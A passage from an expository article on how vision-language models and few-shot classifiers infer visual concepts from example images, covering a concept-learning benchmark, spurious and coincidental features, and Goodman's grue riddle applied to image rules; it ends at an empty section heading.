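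This comparison can understate perception problems. A model that can't reason gains little from correct attributes, so its perception gap is small however poorly it reads the images. Ogata and colleagues therefore also started from each model's own readings and corrected one ability at a time, either supplying the true attributes or passing the readings to a program that reasons perfectly. Correct attributes raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 0.719 to 0.849, while perfect reasoning raised it only to 0.793. This suggests that perception is the model's greater problem, whereas the gaps had pointed to reasoning. By this measure, reasoning is the greater problem for nine of the 16 open-weight models and perception for seven.

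The open-weight models found it especially hard to combine evidence from several negative examples. The feathered, plain horse rules out both texture and pattern. Two other negatives could do the same together, with a feathered, striped horse ruling out texture and a scaly, plain pig ruling out pattern. Under the single-attribute assumption, the pair determines the same answer as the one horse. Yet even when given the true attributes as text, Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.954 on the easier episodes to 0.717 on those that required combining negatives. The commercial models worked from pictures, and their scores fell much less. GPT-6.1 Terra went from 0.896 to 0.874 and Gemini 4 Argon from 0.906 to 0.902.

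If conjunctions are allowed, the pair of negatives eliminates fewer rules than the single horse does. The pair leaves five rules, because neither animal is both feathered and plain, so neither refutes the rule that requires both.

### Hypothesise, eliminate, apply

Ogata and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning by dividing it among separate calls to the same model. The model describes the support images, lists ways they differ and proposes up to five candidate rules. It then checks each candidate against each support image with a yes-or-no question and applies the best one to the test image. The procedure doesn't give the model any attribute categories or indicate that one attribute defines the concept.

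Compared with the bare prompt, the separate calls raised Qwen3-VL 32B from 0.551 to 0.693, Gemma 4 31B from 0.605 to 0.658 and InternVL3.5 38B from 0.584 to 0.660. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call gave 0.595, 0.625 and 0.552, respectively. For Qwen and InternVL, the separate calls also outperformed the prompt that named the categories and the single-attribute restriction.

The elimination step gives a candidate one point if it applies to the positive example and one point for each negative it rejects, and the highest score wins. "The animal is a camel" and "the animal is a feathered camel" would both get full marks on the feathered camel and horse. A tie goes to the candidate the model listed earlier, and the prompt asks for the most likely candidate first, so the choice would still depend on the model's initial preference. Checking the candidates more carefully can't change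 that, because both fit all the evidence.

### Quine's rabbit

The benchmark takes its name from an example in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and guesses that the word means "rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how the linguist might test the guess by pointing to other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl. But "undetached rabbit part" passes the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. The linguist could point to the ear and the foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that the linguist can't find out which translation is correct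 because no fact settles it.

Many psychologists take Quine's example to show that a word has infinitely many possible meanings, and that learning would be impossible unless something ruled most of them out in advance. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, reply that a word can be learned even with infinitely many candidates. Their idealised learner infers a set of possible meanings each time it hears a word, and keeps only those it has inferred every time. It can reach the right meaning in finite time, provided that it can rank the candidates by plausibility, even very weakly, and that each wrong meaning has some chance of being absent from the set on any occasion. They concede that elimination can't separate two meanings that always apply to the same situations, which they think was Quine's real concern. In that case, the learner has to find one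 meaning more plausible than the other.

The benchmark's rival descriptions are easier to separate than Quine's. A picture of a scaly camel fits "camel" but not "feathered camel". But as captions, Quine's "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit part" agree on every possible image, so an auditor who cares only about labels can ignore the difference.

### When nobody can list the attributes

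Counting 2ⁿ − 1 rules requires a list of n attributes, and the photographs in the other half of the benchmark don't come with one. Ogata and colleagues collected photographs of 297 newly described species (285 animals and 12 fungi) and used them to build 1,480 episodes. Each episode has one positive and three negatives. The negatives may be as distant as members of the same phylum or as close as members of the same genus, and the test negatives come from the same group.

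With the bare prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 at the phylum level and 0.757 at the genus level. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.926 and 0.762. In the synthetic episodes, the support images determine every label under the single-attribute assumption. Ogata and colleagues can't guarantee this here, because they have no list of attributes from which to compute the surviving rules. A wrong answer at the genus level may therefore mean that the model misread the images, that it reasoned badly, or that the four support images didn't determine the answer, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

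The intended concept may also be missing from the candidates. Ogata and colleagues point out that the features separating a new species from its relatives often have no established name, so the rule may not be expressible in text. If a model has to state its concept in a sentence, every sentence that fits the support images could then be a rival to the intended rule. For the photographs, they used cropped parts of the positive image as candidates instead of sentences. In one episode, the model picked out a barbel, a whisker-like organ near a fish's mouth, and classified all the test images correctly. With crops as candidates, the full procedure raised average balanced accuracy over the bare prompt from 0.854 to 0.865 for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 0.834 to 0.855 for Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it from 0.847 to 0.829 for InternVL3.5 38B. At the genus level, Qwen and Gemma scored almost the same with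 the procedure as without it.

Rules don't have to be conjunctions either. CURI, for example, includes concepts such as "every object is a sphere or green". Allowing other kinds of rule greatly increases the number that fit the same examples. The synthetic animals have eight shapes, five textures and five patterns, which make 200 combinations. If every way of sorting these into yes and no counts as a rule, there are 2²⁰⁰ rules. The feathered camel and the feathered horse fix two of the 200 answers and leave 2¹⁹⁸ rules. Exactly half of these rules include any given one of the other 198 combinations, and half exclude it. So no support set, however large, could be sufficient for a combination that it doesn't contain.

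Excluding even simple unintended rules from a set of photographs takes deliberate work. Ogata and colleagues took their positive images from taxonomic publications and many of their negatives from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife observations. A rule about photographic style could have fit the support images as well as a rule about the animal, so they cut out every organism, painted the background black, and added some negatives from publications. They then compared how often each model wrongly accepted test negatives from the two sources. The rates were close for every model, which suggests that none relied on the source of the image.

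## Features that the example images share by accident

Most photographs show more than their subject, unlike the cut-out organisms that Ogata and colleagues used. If four pictures of birds all include a tree branch, for instance, "there is a branch in the picture" fits the support set just as well as "there is a bird in the picture".

The branches may be there by chance, or because the pictures come from a source in which birds usually sit on branches. If it is chance, more pictures from the same source will soon include birds without branches. Otherwise, most of the new pictures will have branches too.

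### Coincidences and built-in correlations

Suppose half the pictures in a collection contain a branch, whether or not they contain a bird. The probability that four bird pictures drawn at random all contain a branch is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. For ten pictures, it is 1 in 1,024. When every positive example contains a branch, the branch is a coincidental feature, meaning that the examples share it by chance and it isn't part of the intended concept. "Contains a branch" is an ordinary description, unlike the contrived rules that philosophers construct to match a concept on every observed case and differ from it elsewhere.

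Now suppose that 95% of the bird pictures contain a branch, but only 20% of the others do. This correlation comes from the source of the images. Ten bird pictures will all have a branch about 60% of the time. A larger sample will eventually include a bird without one, such as a bird on open water, which refutes the rule that every bird picture has a branch. But a learner that tolerates some errors can still use branches to identify birds, because this gives the right answer for 95% of the bird pictures and 80% of the others. In CLEVR, every metal object is shiny, so even a larger sample will never include an exception.

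Real datasets contain such correlations. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with few blond men. A classifier trained on it to recognise blond hair can come to rely on the person's sex. The paper also uses Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled for cancer, in which scanners and staining differ between hospitals. Bender and colleagues warn that validation images from the same pool as the training images may carry the same correlation, which makes accuracy on them a poor guide. Such images make it easier to catch a coincidence that is limited to the training images. If half of the birds in a collection have no branch near them, a model that relies on branches will miss about half of the birds in a random test set. Breaking a correlation that runs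 through the whole pool requires images from elsewhere or images made for the purpose, like the altered faces that Bender and colleagues generate and add to the training data.

Researchers often use "spurious" for both cases. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) calls an attribute spurious for a class if some images of the class have it and others don't. That covers the branch, whether it got there by chance or by habit, but not CLEVR's shiny finish, which every metal object has. The definition therefore leaves out the correlation that is hardest to detect.

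### How many coincidences to expect

Suppose there are k irrelevant features, and each is present in any given picture with probability p, regardless of the label and of the other pictures. The probability that one particular feature appears in all n positives is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Adding this up over all k features gives the expected number that the positives share by accident:

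k·pⁿ

For 50 features, the formula gives these values:

| Positives | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.4 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.9 |

Four positives should share about three irrelevant features on average if each feature is in half of all pictures (p = 0.5), and about 20 if each is in 80% of them (p = 0.8). It takes six positives to bring the expected number below one at p = 0.5, and 18 at p = 0.8. The number of positives needed grows slowly with the number of features, because each additional positive multiplies the expected number shared by p. A thousand times as many features would require only about 10 more positives at p = 0.5, and about 31 more at p = 0.8.

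Negatives help a great deal. To separate the two groups perfectly, a feature must be present in all n positives and absent from all m negatives. Each absence has probability 1 − p, so the expected number of accidental separators is

k·pⁿ·(1−p)ᵐ

Suppose there are 1,000 features, each present in an image with probability p. At p = 0.5, with five positive and five negative images, the expected number of features that appear in every positive and no negative by accident is 1,000/1,024, or about one. At p = 0.8, all five positives would share about 328 features, but the expected number also absent from all five negatives is only 0.1, because a feature this common usually appears in some of the negatives too. With n positives and m negatives, a feature is most likely to separate the groups by accident when p = n/(n + m), which is 0.5 when the groups are equal in size.

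This formula counts only rules of the form "the picture has the feature". If the learner also considers rules such as "there is no branch", the formula needs the extra term k·(1−p)ⁿ·pᵐ, which doubles the count in the example with p = 0.5. Rules that combine features add far more. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and if the features are independent, both members of a pair are present in a quarter of all pictures. The expected number of pairs that separate five positives from five negatives is then 499,500 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75⁵, or about 116. The same kind of accident can happen in puzzles drawn on coloured grids, where a rule can combine many properties of cells and shapes.

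It is hard to say what k should be for photographs. Zheng and colleagues had a captioning model describe the test images of miniImageNet, a standard few-shot dataset, and collected 1,111 different nouns and adjectives, an average of about 190 per class. Another captioning model produced 2,032 words, an average of 254 per class. These counts include some words for the classes themselves. Most of the words presumably apply to few pictures, and rare features add almost nothing to the number shared. If 190 features each had p = 0.1, four positives would share only 0.02 of them on average. But a network can respond to textures and lighting that no caption mentions, so the captions may miss many of the features that matter.

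### When the independence assumption fails

The formulas hold even when features tend to occur together, as grass and daylight do, because expected values add whether or not the features are independent. Correlation changes how much the number of shared features varies between support sets. If the 50 features at p = 0.5 were independent, only about 4% of support sets with four positives would have no accidental feature in common. If the features come in clusters, more support sets have none and others have a great many.

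The formulas assume that every feature is equally common, which is never true. Suppose that 25 of the 50 features have p = 0.9 and the other 25 have p = 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but four positives share about 16 features instead of three. Separators become rarer, because very common features turn up among the negatives and very rare ones are missing from the positives. In the example with five pictures of each kind, a thousand features split this way would produce 0.006 separators, compared with about one when all the features are equally common.

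The most serious problem arises when the pictures are not independent. Suppose all the positives come from one photo shoot, and each of 1,000 background features has probability p = 0.5 of being in every picture of a shoot and is otherwise in none. The positives then share about 500 of these features, however many pictures there are. If the negatives come from a different shoot, about 250 features appear in every positive and no negative, whereas none do if all the pictures come from the same shoot. Taking positives and negatives in the same place therefore helps more than taking more pictures of each.

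Designers can also choose pictures to make accidents rarer. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) built each puzzle in *Bongard-OpenWorld* from six positive and six negative photographs. They used a language model to write descriptions of positives that add varied distracting objects to the concept, and descriptions of negatives that only partly overlap with it. Annotators then searched for matching images. For "animals are running", some negatives should show animals that are not running. Grass and other things that tend to accompany animals will then appear on both sides. With 1,000 features at p = 0.5, random choice would leave 0.24 accidental separators in such a puzzle, and the design should lower that number.

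### Experiments with misleading support images

A feature that the example images share by accident does harm only if a classifier uses it. In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (2021), Luo, Wei and colleagues gave early evidence that few-shot classifiers use backgrounds. They cropped part of miniImageNet by hand so that each picture showed little beyond the main object. Two standard classifiers then sorted test images into five new classes, with five support images per class. Cropping the support and test images consistently raised accuracy, whether or not the training images were cropped. Earlier work had found that backgrounds help in ordinary classification, because the test classes are the same as the training classes. In few-shot learning the classes are new, so associations learned between old classes and their backgrounds can mislead the classifier.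 But cropping also makes the object larger and removes other objects, so the gain may not come entirely from removing misleading backgrounds.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MetaCoCo*, kept the backgrounds and varied whether they matched between the support and test images. Their dataset has 175,637 photographs of 100 kinds of object in 155 contexts, such as a dog on grass or in snow. Accuracy was higher when the contexts matched. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports that accuracy on sound recordings also dropped when the background sounds no longer matched, and dropped further when test clips more often had the background of another class's support clips.

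Zheng and colleagues came closest to producing coincidental features on purpose. They used the words from the captioning model to build five-class tasks. For each class they picked one attribute, such as water for lions, and chose support images that all had it and lacked the attributes picked for the other four classes. The test images of lions had no water, and some had an attribute picked for another class. Among the eligible test images, they preferred those with few other common attributes, to leave the classifier fewer other cues.

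The researchers tested ten few-shot methods on 3,000 tasks for each setting. Their measure was the accuracy on the worst of the five classes in each task, averaged over tasks. It was lower on the constructed tasks than on random ones for every method, on all three datasets, with one support image per class and with five. For the prototype method, which averages each class's support images, the percentages were as follows:

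| Dataset | Support images per class | Random tasks | Misleading tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 21.96 | 14.03 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 51.95 | 32.07 |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 27.13 | 14.50 |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 62.53 | 30.95 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 1 | 46.61 | 34.62 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 5 | 75.68 | 60.06 |

Zheng and colleagues observe that the gap generally grows from one support image to five, and attribute this to more images demonstrating the false association more strongly. But accuracy on random tasks is also higher with five images, so there is more to lose. On miniImageNet, the prototype method loses 36% of its random-task score with one image and 38% with five. For the birds, the proportion falls from 26% to 21%. The safer conclusion is that extra examples do little to protect a classifier when someone has selected them all to share the same feature, because the feature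 then accompanies the class in every example, much as it would if the two were really correlated.

The size of the drop also depends on the test images. With five support images per class on miniImageNet, the ten methods lost an average of 5.1 points when the test images only lacked their own class's attribute, 13.3 when they could also have another class's attribute, and 15.1 with the full procedure. In a random task, a test image might lack the shared feature, but it would seldom suggest the wrong class so clearly. The results from the full procedure therefore show what can happen in a bad case, and the drop from an ordinary accident is probably closer to 5.1 points.

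### Whether pretraining settles which features matter

The classifiers in these experiments were small networks, and the miniImageNet ones were trained on only 64 classes. One can object that a modern vision-language model, trained on many images of birds with and without branches, already distinguishes the bird from the branch. The formulas would then count features that a well-trained model would never use.

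*Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose 32 example images for a vision-language model, gives some support for this. The usual method picks the images most similar to the test image, but these may share irrelevant attributes with it. The researchers replaced half of them with images that resembled the test image except in one important attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. On the CUB bird dataset, this raised Gemma3-4B's accuracy from 65.40% to 71.97%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 82.15% to 82.17%. Gains were also smaller for the larger of the two Gemma models. The stronger models may already have been ignoring irrelevant attributes, or the examples chosen for similarity may have included few misleading ones, since nobody had selected them to mislead.

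Tests without support images give mixed results on how well pretraining protects a model from misleading backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On one test, CLIP did worse than a classifier trained without protection against misleading backgrounds. In one setting of another test, with four dog breeds on six kinds of background, CLIP had the best overall results. Qwen3-VL-Thinking was more competitive than CLIP on the first test, but it was helped by a prompt that identified the background as misleading. Writing such a prompt requires knowing which feature is misleading.

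*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of misleading association from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 large models answered 37.1% of the resulting multiple-choice questions correctly. This score doesn't represent typical accuracy, because the benchmark was built from questions a model had already failed. The models tested are also now more than a year old. Still, the benchmark shows that large-scale pretraining produces misleading associations of its own.

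Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found that example images can correct such associations. Asked how many legs are visible on a peacock edited to have three, a model may answer "2", because peacocks have two. With 16 examples from the same kind of task, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on edited images that contradicted its training priors, and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. So examples can outweigh what a model learned in pretraining, which counts against the objection. If varied examples can draw a model towards what is in the picture, examples that share an accidental feature might draw it towards that feature. Wang and colleagues did not test this. To rule out shortcuts, they balanced the labels in their examples and mixed edited with ordinary images where they could. None of the other studies of pretrained models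 described here gives a model support images that all share an accidental background and then removes that background from the test images.

Pretraining may also give a model a preference between shared features when the designers' choice between them is arbitrary. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) showed three models several objects of the same colour and shape under a made-up name, then asked whether the name applied to objects that matched only in colour or only in shape. Across this and two related tasks, the models favoured shape on average, though how strongly varied by model and task. That preference leads to the wrong answer when the name stands for a colour rather than a shape.

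Whether a feature such as the background is irrelevant depends on the concept. Knowing about birds isn't enough to determine whether the designers meant "bird" or "bird on a branch". One concept in *Bongard-OpenWorld* is "a bench near trees", which a model would get wrong if it had learned to ignore whatever is behind a bench.

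## Grue-like rules for images

A rule about branches can fit a few bird pictures by luck, but more varied pictures will usually refute it. One can also build a rule that agrees with the intended concept on every picture anyone has examined and differs from it only on others. Even carefully chosen examples would not rule it out.

### Goodman's argument

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called it the "new riddle of induction". The old riddle, David Hume's, was that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. The new riddle is which regularities we should extend to new cases, given that we extend some. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that it is not about our inability to justify such predictions, an inability we may simply have to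 accept.

Goodman's example uses an invented colour word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Some retellings, such as *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), describe grue things as turning from green to blue at t, but Goodman's definition doesn't require anything to change colour. An emerald that miners first uncover after t is grue if it is blue, and it may have been blue for millions of years.

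The argument runs as follows:

1. Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is green.
2. Every one of those emeralds is also grue, because it is green and someone observed it before t.
3. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, since each is true of every case so far.
4. The two statements disagree about any emerald that nobody observes before t. According to one it is green, and according to the other it is blue.
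5. If fitting the observations were enough to justify a prediction, both predictions would be justified, although they can't both be true.

So fit alone doesn't justify the prediction that the next emerald will be green. To keep that prediction, we have to find some other difference between the two statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the lesson as a need to distinguish projectible predicates from non-projectible ones. We may extend a projectible predicate from observed cases to unobserved ones.

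### A red triangle, up to five objects

For images, the number of objects in a scene can replace the time of observation. Let R(x) = 1 if scene x contains a red triangle and 0 if it doesn't, and let B(x) do the same for a blue triangle. Now define a rule g:

g(x) = R(x) if the scene has at most five objects

g(x) = B(x) if it has more than five

Suppose the designers' concept is "contains a red triangle" and every support and test scene has four or five objects, as in the pictures that Andreas and colleagues used. Then g labels every image in both sets correctly. It would also be correct on any further image from the same source, so the two rules are extensionally equivalent over that source. They can come apart once a scene has six objects:

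| Triangles in a scene with six objects | "Contains a red triangle" | g |
|---|---|---|
| red but no blue | yes | no |
| blue but no red | no | yes |
| both red and blue | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no |

If each of the six objects is randomly given one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, only about 17% of scenes belong in the top two rows. So most pictures with a sixth object would not show the difference either.

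Aaronson and colleagues offer a version for photographs. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using images whose top-left pixel is always red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The network should learn x, but the training images fit x ⊕ y just as well, where ⊕ is "exclusive or" and x ⊕ y is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The rules agree when the pixel is red, but x ⊕ y swaps the two labels when it is yellow. Aaronson and colleagues say that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail this way, and they want to explain why not, given that a network can represent the two rules almost equally easily.

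Before time t, nobody can use an emerald to test whether "green" or "grue" is the right description. The visual rules are easier to test, because anyone can draw a sixth object or change a pixel today.

Grue-like rules also differ from ordinary rivals such as "contains a branch", which applies the same test to every picture and fits a support set only by chance. But g fits every example with at most five objects because it matches the intended rule on all of them, so adding more such examples would provide no evidence against it.

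A rule that changes its test at some boundary can be reasonable. Mountain hares are brown in summer and white in winter, so "brown if the trees are in leaf, white if there is snow" is a sensible rule for recognising them, and we know why their coats change. But nothing in the support images, or in anything else we know about triangles, suggests that a sixth object should change the required colour from red to blue.

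### Why no finite test set excludes them all

A single picture can refute g, such as a scene with six objects that include a red triangle but no blue one. But the limit of five was arbitrary, and a similar rule could switch colours after six or seven objects. A scene with twenty objects, again with a red triangle and no blue one, refutes every rule of this form whose limit is below twenty. It doesn't refute a rule with a limit of twenty, or one that switches to blue only for scenes with between six and ten objects. Even if someone tested every possible number of objects, rules that switch at a certain shade of background would remain.

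For any finite set of correctly labelled images and any image z outside it, we can define a rule that agrees with the intended concept on every image except z, where it gives the opposite answer. This rule matches every label in the set. Adding z with its correct label refutes that rule, but we can construct another in the same way from any image still outside the set.

If a domain has N possible images and s of them are labelled, 2ᴺ⁻ˢ rules fit the labels, as with the synthetic animals. Each new label halves that number, and only labelling the whole domain reduces it to one. Even black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels number 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to label. An auditor may decide to ignore the far-fetched rules, but test results alone can't justify that decision.

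### Habit, kinds and natural properties

Goodman's own answer is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it to make predictions far more often. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, he says we should project the one with the better entrenched predicates. Words that apply to the same things are equally entrenched, so a French word for green is as well entrenched as the English one. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction requires "right categorization" as well as certain formal relations between sentences. On his view, a system of categories is neither true nor false, but using the wrong one makes an induction invalid.

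By this standard "contains a red triangle" easily beats g. But Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment fails as a solution, like the earlier proposals Goodman had rejected. One difficulty is that a community that had always predicted with "grue" would be equally entitled to expect blue emeralds. If we think that community is mistaken, the reason can't be its habits. Entrenchment also offers little guidance about new concepts, because a feature that nobody has named, like many that distinguish a new species, is unlikely to have much of a record of past predictions.

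Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traces these habits to an "innate flair" for natural kinds, the groups into which we sort things by similarity. For example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argues that without a prior sense of similarity, all stimuli would be equally alike and no animal could form a habit. He thinks this sense, to the extent that it fits regularities in nature, is presumably a product of natural selection, and that science later refines it.

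Quine's argument plausibly explains why people say "green", but it faces the same riddle if it is used to justify that choice. Natural selection has worked only on past cases, and a sense of similarity that has succeeded so far but will fail after t would have served our ancestors just as well. The argument also doesn't apply to a neural network, which has no such ancestry. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) makes this point with adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to mislabel them. These errors may come from real patterns in the data that people can't make sense of. If so, a network can have a workable sense of similarity that differs from ours, and may extend a concept to new images in ways we would find as strange as grue.

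David Lewis located the difference between green and grue in the world rather than in the observer. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) distinguishes natural properties, which make the things that share them really alike, from the endless other ways of grouping things. Naturalness comes in degrees. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "being electrically charged" as more natural than "being electrically charged and not part of a fish". Green is likewise more natural than grue, because grue combines two unlike conditions.

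To use this answer, an auditor needs a way to find out which properties are natural. Lewis thinks physicists discover them together with the laws of nature, but physics offers little help with labelling photographs. In the same list, "being a cappuccino" is less natural than "being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules". Most concepts in image datasets are like "being a cappuccino", so an auditor has to compare degrees of unnaturalness. Philosophers also dispute whether Lewis's theory needs perfectly natural properties at all. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham set out to rework his accounts of laws and other matters without them.

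### Simplicity, and simple in which language

Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which colour words a language treats as basic. Most people's first reply to him is that "green" is simpler, because grue has a date in its definition and g has a limit on the number of objects. Goodman answered by defining a thing as "bleen" if it is blue and someone observes it before t, or if it is green and nobody does. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to include the date, because a thing is green if it is grue and someone observes it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

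The visual rule has the same symmetry. Let h be the rule that checks for a blue triangle when there are at most five objects and for a red one when there are more. Then:

R(x) = g(x) if the scene has at most five objects

R(x) = h(x) if it has more than five

Someone who had words for g and h but not for red and blue triangles would have to mention the number of objects to explain our concept.

One can object that the two languages aren't equal, because a person can see a red triangle without counting the other objects but has to count them to apply g. This objection relies on a fact about human perception, as Quine's answer does. A network computes its answer from all the pixels at once, so we can't assume that the same things are easy for it to compute.

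Lewis's argument about vocabulary is more general. For any theory, one can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds. The theory can then be stated as the single axiom "everything is F". Simplicity therefore means nothing unless the choice of basic words is limited, and Lewis would limit them to words for perfectly natural properties. Aaronson takes a similar view in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), remarking that concepts defined "against the grain of the world" will lead to wrong predictions, but he doesn't claim that complexity theory solves the riddle.

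Aaronson and colleagues define simplicity more precisely. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the available features, and they prefer sparse rules. In their model of the emeralds, the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the kind of stone, while the grue rule also uses the time. Similarly, "contains a red triangle" uses one feature of a scene, while g uses three (the red triangle, the blue triangle and the number of objects).

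They also prove when a sparse rule will carry over to new data. The number of training examples needed is roughly proportional to

(d + k log n) / ε

where n is the number of features, ε is the error rate one will tolerate, and d measures how flexible the rules are on any k features. With that many examples, every k-sparse rule that fits them will very probably have an error of at most ε on new data as well. The new data may differ completely from the training data in other respects, but the features that the learned rule and the true rule use must together have the same distribution as before.

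This condition limits how far the theorem addresses the grue problem. If a model has learned "contains a red triangle", the theorem's guarantee extends to scenes with more objects, provided red triangles are as common as before. If it has learned g, the number of objects is one of the features in use, so the guarantee does not extend to scenes with six. This weaker guarantee for g does not show that a learner will avoid g; only the preference for sparsity shows that.

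An experiment with census records gives the preference some support. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on Californian data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. Models that used about 100 of the 711 columns had a balanced accuracy of 0.875 on held-out Californians and 0.868 on Texans. Models that used about 700 had 0.876 on Californians but 0.773 on Texans. They describe this as an association between sparsity and performance on new data. The experiment concerns ordinary irrelevant features, not contrived rules.

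Goodman's reply applies to features as well as words. If the list of features for a scene contained the values of g and h instead of R and B, g would use one feature and "contains a red triangle" would use three. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account needs distinguished features, and suggest that experience supplies them, for example through separate visual and auditory channels. But for a photograph, the features that arrive separately are pixels. Recognising a cat may take thousands of them, so the rule that also checks the top-left pixel uses at most one more, and none if the cat detector already uses that pixel.

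An extension of the theory covers rules that depend on a few combinations of features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but not the kind Goodman described, because swapping red for blue only when there are more than five objects is not a rotation or any other linear change.

Excluding rules that mention the number of objects would easily ban g, but a rule could still use the top-left pixel. Scorzato makes the same point about grue. Goodman chose it as a minimal example of a wider problem, so an answer that deals only with grue does not solve the riddle.

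### Whether plain English keeps them out

Models that state their concepts in words might seem safe from these rules. L3's captions all describe a spatial relation between two objects, so none could express a limit of five objects. A current vision-language model could write a description that includes this limit, but a reader would immediately notice that it was odd. If the model instead writes "a red triangle is above a circle", the description is plainly not grue-like.

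The rule the model follows may be grue-like all the same. L3's answer, f(x; w), depends on the network f as well as on the image and the sentence. Suppose f interprets every caption in its ordinary sense, and let w′ be the caption w with "red" and "blue" exchanged. Now imagine another network, f′:

f′(x; w) = f(x; w) if the scene has at most five objects

f′(x; w) = f(x; w′) if it has more than five

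If every training scene has four or five objects, f and f′ give the same probability for every training picture and caption, so their training losses are identical. They also select the same sentence when given the same candidate sentences and support images. But in a scene with six objects, f′ outputs yes for "a red triangle is above a circle" when the triangle is blue. The contrived rule is in the network's interpretation of "red", so nobody could find it by reading the caption.

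There is no evidence that any trained network swaps colours so neatly. A network is more likely to depart from ordinary meaning in an irregular way. A crowded scene may contain smaller shapes than the training scenes did, and the numbers that represent it may be unlike any that f received in training. Even on ordinary scenes, L3 made many mistakes with the true caption. A large vision-language model has been trained on many crowded pictures, so a switch at the sixth object is very implausible. For such a model, the risk is greater with images unlike most of its training data.

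Adding words to the description doesn't solve the problem. If the model wrote "a red triangle is above a circle, however many objects there are", the network could interpret the extra phrase just as oddly. Saul Kripke's "quus" raises the same difficulty about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines quus as an operation that gives x + y when the sum is below 57 and 5 otherwise, so someone who has only ever added small numbers could have meant either quus or addition by "plus". Lewis discusses a similar argument by Hilary Putnam, that any attempt to fix what our words refer to only adds more words in need of interpretation. Lewis agrees that stipulation alone can't fix their meaning and concludes that something outside language must help. He again appeals to natural properties, arguing that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation of a word is the one that gives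 it the more natural meaning, which for "red" is the ordinary color.

This may settle what the sentence means, but an auditor also needs to know what the model will do. Lewis points out that a person who intends to add might, when given very large numbers, do neither addition nor its odd rival and just put the homework aside. His intention can then be clear even though nothing he would do reveals it. A classifier like L3's, however, returns an answer for every picture, including one with six objects, and that answer depends on the network's weights, not on the best interpretation of the model's words. An auditor can therefore be right that "red" means red in the model's description and still wrong about which label the model will give.

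## What makes a learner prefer one fitting rule to another

Suppose a learner has seen four pictures of red triangles, all labelled "yes", and now has to label a blue triangle. The rules "triangle" and "red triangle" both fit the four pictures, but they give different labels for the blue one. To choose between them, the learner needs a prior, a preference among rules that it has before it sees any examples.

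Every learner that generalises has a prior, even if nobody wrote it down. A learner that weighted all possible rules equally could only guess at each new image, because half of the rules that fit the examples would accept it. If one network accepts the blue triangle and another rejects it after the same four pictures, they have different priors, even if neither contains anything like a list of rules.

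### Three sources of the preference

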